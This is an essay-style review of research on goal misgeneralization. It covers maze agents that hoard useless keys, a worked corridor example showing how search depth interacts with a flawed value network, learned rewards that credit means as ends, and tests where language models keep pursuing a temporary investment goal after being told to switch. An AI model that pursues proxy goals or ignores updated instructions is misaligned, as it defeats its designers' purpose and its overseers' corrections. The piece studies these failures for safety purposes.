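*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) tested agents in mazes containing keys and chests. An agent picks up any key it touches, uses up one key to open each chest, and earns a reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In the test mazes the ratio was reversed and half the keys were useless, but the agents still went out of their way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory.

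These agents acted on a policy network without search, so the experiment shows the habit but doesn't test whether deliberation would correct it. It is also hard to tell from behaviour alone what an agent has learned to pursue. In another of the games, CoinRun, the coin was always beside a wall at the right end during training. The value network rated positions near the end highly, whether or not a coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the wall. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it kept going right, even though the value network gave its highest rating to the spot just before the wall. Apparently the policy had learned to go right, while the value network had learned to favour the wall. An agent searching with those values would probably have stopped at the wall unless its search looked far enough to find the coin.

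Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, ran a similar test with different mixtures of training mazes. Most mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the rest had 10 keys and 3 chests. With ordinary training, agents stopped collecting too many keys only when about 10 percent or more of the mazes had more keys than chests. In a simpler task, a mouse had to learn to go to the cheese and not to the dish it usually lay on. There, it was enough for the cheese to be away from the dish in 1 percent of the mazes.

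They also prove that rare exceptions may not be enough to rule out the wrong goal. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, that a fraction α of the training mazes distinguish the two goals, and that training stops within ε of the best possible average score. If α is no larger than ε, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can still meet that threshold. The theorem doesn't establish that training will find such a policy, but the experiments suggest that it often does.

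Their remedy is to train more on mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. When the researchers supplied that best score exactly, the strongest version of the method worked at every nonzero share of unusual mazes they tried. When the method had to estimate the best score from the agent's past results, it did worse on the keys-and-chests task than ordinary training did. The agent seldom reached a high score by chance in mazes with few chests, so the method did not detect the agent's shortfall there. Regret-guided training in Go has a similar weakness when neither player finds the refutation.

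Learned values can also outlast the rewards that produced them. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach one object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then retrained most of them to reach another. When later offered pairs of objects, the agents still favoured features of the first goal, even features that the second goal lacked. Their choices were fairly consistent, since one score per object was enough to predict with about 90 percent accuracy which of two objects an agent would reach more often. But the first object was never a means to the second, so the experiment is evidence that old values persist, but not that agents come to value means as ends.

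### A corridor with one useless key

A small example shows how much search it can take to correct the mistake. An agent stands in a corridor holding one key. The only chest, worth 1, is five steps to the right. Two steps to the left is a second key, which is useless because the agent already has one for the chest. The agent searches with an exact simulator, but its value network was trained in mazes full of chests. The network adds 0.6 for each key the agent holds at the point where a line of search stops. That was a fair estimate in training, when almost every key eventually opened a chest.

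The table gives the score of two plans, which is the reward collected plus the credit for keys:

| Search depth | Fetch the second key first | Go straight to the chest | Preferred plan |
|--|--|--|--|
| 3 steps | 1.2 | 0.6 | Key |
| 5 steps | 1.2 | 1.0 | Key |
| 9 steps | 1.6 | 1.0 | Key |
| To the end of the episode | 1.0, after nine steps | 1.0, after five steps | Chest, if earlier rewards count slightly more |

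At a depth of five, the search finds the chest but ranks opening it below fetching the second key. Opening the chest adds 1 but uses up a key credited at 0.6, for a net gain of 0.4, while the second key adds 0.6. After the agent fetches that key, the chest is seven steps away. Every five-step sequence now scores 1.2, so the search gives the agent no reason to move towards the chest.

At a depth of nine, the agent can fetch the key and still open the chest, so the detour looks better than it did at shallower depths. At a depth of twelve, it can open the chest first and then walk back for the key, which also scores 1.6. The order may now be right, but the plan still includes a seven-step walk to a useless key. The credit for the extra key disappears only when every line of the search runs to the end of the episode, where leftover keys are worth nothing.

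Deeper search can even bring the mistake back. If the network values each key at 0.3, a five-step search scores going straight to the chest at 1.0 and fetching the key first at 0.6, so the agent goes straight to the chest. A nine-step search raises the score for fetching the key first to 1.3, while going straight to the chest stays at 1.0, so the agent fetches the key first.

If there is plenty of time, the detour only delays the agent by four steps. But if the episode has eight steps left, an agent with a five-step search fetches the key and then can't reach the chest in time, so it loses the whole reward. Searching all eight steps would have avoided this. In a large maze with hundreds of steps to go, though, a search can't follow every path to the end and has to rely on the network again.

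Hubinger and colleagues suggested that combining a built-in search with a network trained directly to predict the real goal could avoid some stand-in goals, because training would reward accurate predictions as well as good results. The agent in the corridor has this design. Its predictions were accurate in training, but training contained nothing about spare keys. Hubinger and colleagues also acknowledged that training data doesn't fully determine what a learned model of the goal will predict in situations outside that data.

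### Where the purpose gets lost

What search can do about a habit depends on which part of the system has lost the connection between means and end.

The network may still compute the connection but overrule it. Part of the network might represent that no chest remains for the second key, while a general preference for keys determines the output. A small search can then correct the choice if the value estimates are accurate, as it did for most of the overruled solutions in chess.

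If the right action is instead missing from the proposals, the agent needs more search or a suggestion from outside. Suppose the value network assigns no value to a spare key, but the policy gives going right, toward the chest, a prior of 0.001. Once the search has followed that direction far enough, the chest's value will lead the agent to go right. Root noise, repeated sampling or a remark from a user can get the search to try that direction.

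Neither helps when the evaluation has learned to value the means as an end. The search then examines the right action but scores it too low, as in the corridor. More visits help only if they reach an outcome scored by something other than the network. In the corridor they eventually do, because the reward still counts only chests. But suppose the designers had also trained a network to score finished episodes, and it too gave 0.6 for a leftover key. Fetching the key would then score 1.6 against 1.0 at any depth of nine steps or more, and no amount of search would remove the error.

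*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) explains how a learned reward can come to contain such an error. When Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like the taste or only want to stay healthy. A common method of learning rewards from people's choices assumes that each choice reflects only the rewards within the options shown, not what the person expects to follow. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do take the future into account when comparing single steps, the method can learn each state's long-run value in place of its reward, so that it rewards the agent for reaching states that lead to something good.

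Even a small error of this kind can ruin the result. In their example, an agent waits in an ordinary state, passes through an unpleasant one with a reward of −1 per step, reaches a goal and returns to waiting. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the wait averages 98 steps. A full cycle then averages 100 steps and earns 99, or about 1 per step. If the learned reward for the unpleasant state is 5 instead of −1, completing cycles appears to earn about 1.05 per step, while staying in the unpleasant state appears to earn 5. A perfect planner therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average. A weaker planner that copied how people usually behave would do much better.

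The example needs a goal that the agent can reach only rarely and a means that can keep rewarding it, so a single spare key in a corridor can't do as much damage. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem in more complex environments too, but their theorem covers only the three-state example.

### Language models that have to drop a temporary goal

Language models can reason about what a step is for, so they are a better test of reflection than the maze agents. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B reason through small grids. When a locked door blocked the route, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. But it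 reached the goal in 98.9 percent of those runs, so the key was at most a distraction. The prompt also explained what keys do, which may have suggested that this one mattered.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, looked for early signs of "intrinsification", in which an AI system adopts a means as a permanent goal. They had models manage a simulated investment fund and told them to maximise profit temporarily, as a step towards reducing emissions, and then to switch to low-emission companies. The longer the profit phase lasted, the worse the models were at switching back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases followed the original goal in all 240 runs, some with profit phases of 64 steps, although it sometimes kept a few old holdings.

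When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so the models hadn't simply lost track of distant instructions. They suspect the models were continuing the pattern of their own earlier actions, though many of the differences in these follow-up tests weren't statistically significant.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test on newer models with the goals reversed, so that profit was the final aim. Most models recognised when the temporary phase had ended, but some didn't fully act on this. In the hardest version, each model took over from GPT-4o mini, which had pursued the temporary goal for 32 steps, then for 10 more after it should have switched. Only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated all the drift within ten steps. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks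 but kept the old ones, even though their instructions applied to the whole budget.

Reasoning helped unevenly. When the researchers replaced the goal in the instructions halfway through, Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted the new goal with reasoning on but kept pursuing the old one with reasoning off. Reasoning made little difference to the same model in the version with a temporary goal. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may well do better.

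These tests are also easier than the worrying case, where the habit is in the network's weights and training has discarded its purpose. In the tests, the habit was in the text of the conversation, and the real goal was in the instructions throughout. The models' partial failures are therefore informative, but their successes are weaker evidence about values compiled in training.

### From Go to values

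Go seems to provide an argument against relying on deliberation. The rules settle who has won and the program can simulate every move exactly, but KataGo still chose losing moves in the hardest test positions after a billion visits. If search can't correct a learned judgement under these favourable conditions, deliberation about purposes might do worse, since usually no rules settle what an agent should want.

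One objection is that KataGo lost because an opponent had learned to steer it into rare positions, whereas nobody arranges the corridor to exploit an agent's preference for keys. This only partly weakens the argument, because search also failed in the changed mazes, where there was no opponent. A planner can also exploit its own errors, as an opponent would, by seeking out whatever its evaluation overrates. Marklund and colleagues' perfect planner does this.

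KataGo's error is also a mistaken belief about who is winning, while its aim stays the same. That belief is corrected once the loop is about to be captured, when KataGo's estimate of its chances collapses. An agent that values keys for their own sake gets no such correction when the episode ends and it is holding several, so a mistaken aim is in this respect harder to correct than a mistaken belief.

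In another respect, recovering a purpose may be easier than correcting KataGo's misjudgement. KataGo has to work out a long fight in which the order of moves matters, whereas the agent in the corridor needs only one fact, that no chest is left for the second key. A person or a language model could state that fact in a sentence and reconsider the plan. KataGo's search can't examine its own concept of a safe group or get outside information about it. The Go results are good evidence that more search with the same evaluation can leave a wrong judgement in place, but they provide little evidence about how often agents lose sight of their purposes or whether a different kind of reflection would restore them.

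### How far to trust reflection

Optimists can argue that capable agents usually keep the information they need to recover a habit's purpose. Leela's network computes consequences that are not in its training targets, and a language model can keep a written record of its purpose. Millidge notes that people act from habit when a task is familiar or they are distracted, but can plan afresh when it is new and matters to them. AlphaGo-style programs, by contrast, always use their learned parts the same way. An agent that noticed its habits failing could set them aside, and the stronger models in the fund-management tests tended to return to the original goal more reliably. The argument is persuasive when the agent's evaluation is still sound, or when the agent has a record of the purpose and still accepts it.

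The pessimistic reply is that reflection needs a standard, and training may have changed the standard too. An agent that values keys for themselves can ask whether to keep collecting them and correctly conclude that, by its own standard, it should. Learning the original purpose may not help either. People know that evolution favoured the desires that spread their ancestors' genes, but some still decide not to have children, as Hubinger and colleagues point out. The comparison is imperfect because spreading genes was never those people's own aim. The driver who turns left at the petrol station did once want to avoid the roadworks, and she would probably be glad to be reminded of that. But if she has come to love the left-hand road for its own sake, it is no longer obvious that she is making a mistake.

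The question is clearer for AI systems, because the designers' purpose still matters even if the system no longer shares it. This favours a third position, that deliberation can be trusted when something outside the network scores the outcomes. Such scores, for example a count of opened chests or a proof checker's result, don't depend on what the agent has learned to value. This position has the best experimental support of the three, but it applies only when the search can reach a scored outcome in time and the score measures the right thing. A learned reward that is given for the means rather than the end fails the second condition, and for many purposes nobody has a better score.

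### The case for staying close to habit

A strong prior offers some protection against errors in the score, as it did in MuZero's searches. Hamrick and colleagues found that even with the true simulator, their program's results in the simplified Pac-Man game began to fall at 3,125 simulations per move. They attribute this to errors in the value network and the prior.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, ranks them by estimated score, and draws at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was before, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of ordinary behaviour, even if the score ignores the harm entirely. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the idea, gives the example of a program told to win money on the stock market that has no regard for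 whether it causes a crash. *explained simply quantilizers* notes that this safety reduces capability somewhat, and that the choice of q sets the balance between the two.

A policy prior could supply the ordinary actions. Suppose that in Marklund and colleagues' example, one ordinary plan in a thousand stays in the unpleasant state permanently. A perfect planner always picks that plan, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks it at most once in a hundred times. But the same limit applies to good actions, so a move with a prior probability of 0.0001 can't rise above 0.001, however high its estimated value. The guarantee also limits harm only relative to the ordinary behaviour, which may itself have become harmful since the environment changed.

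A quantilizer doesn't restore a lost purpose either. Suppose the agent in the corridor fetches the spare key 95 percent of the time by habit and goes straight to the chest the other 5 percent. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 goes straight to the chest half the time if its value estimates are accurate, but fetches the key every time if its value network still assigns value to spare keys.
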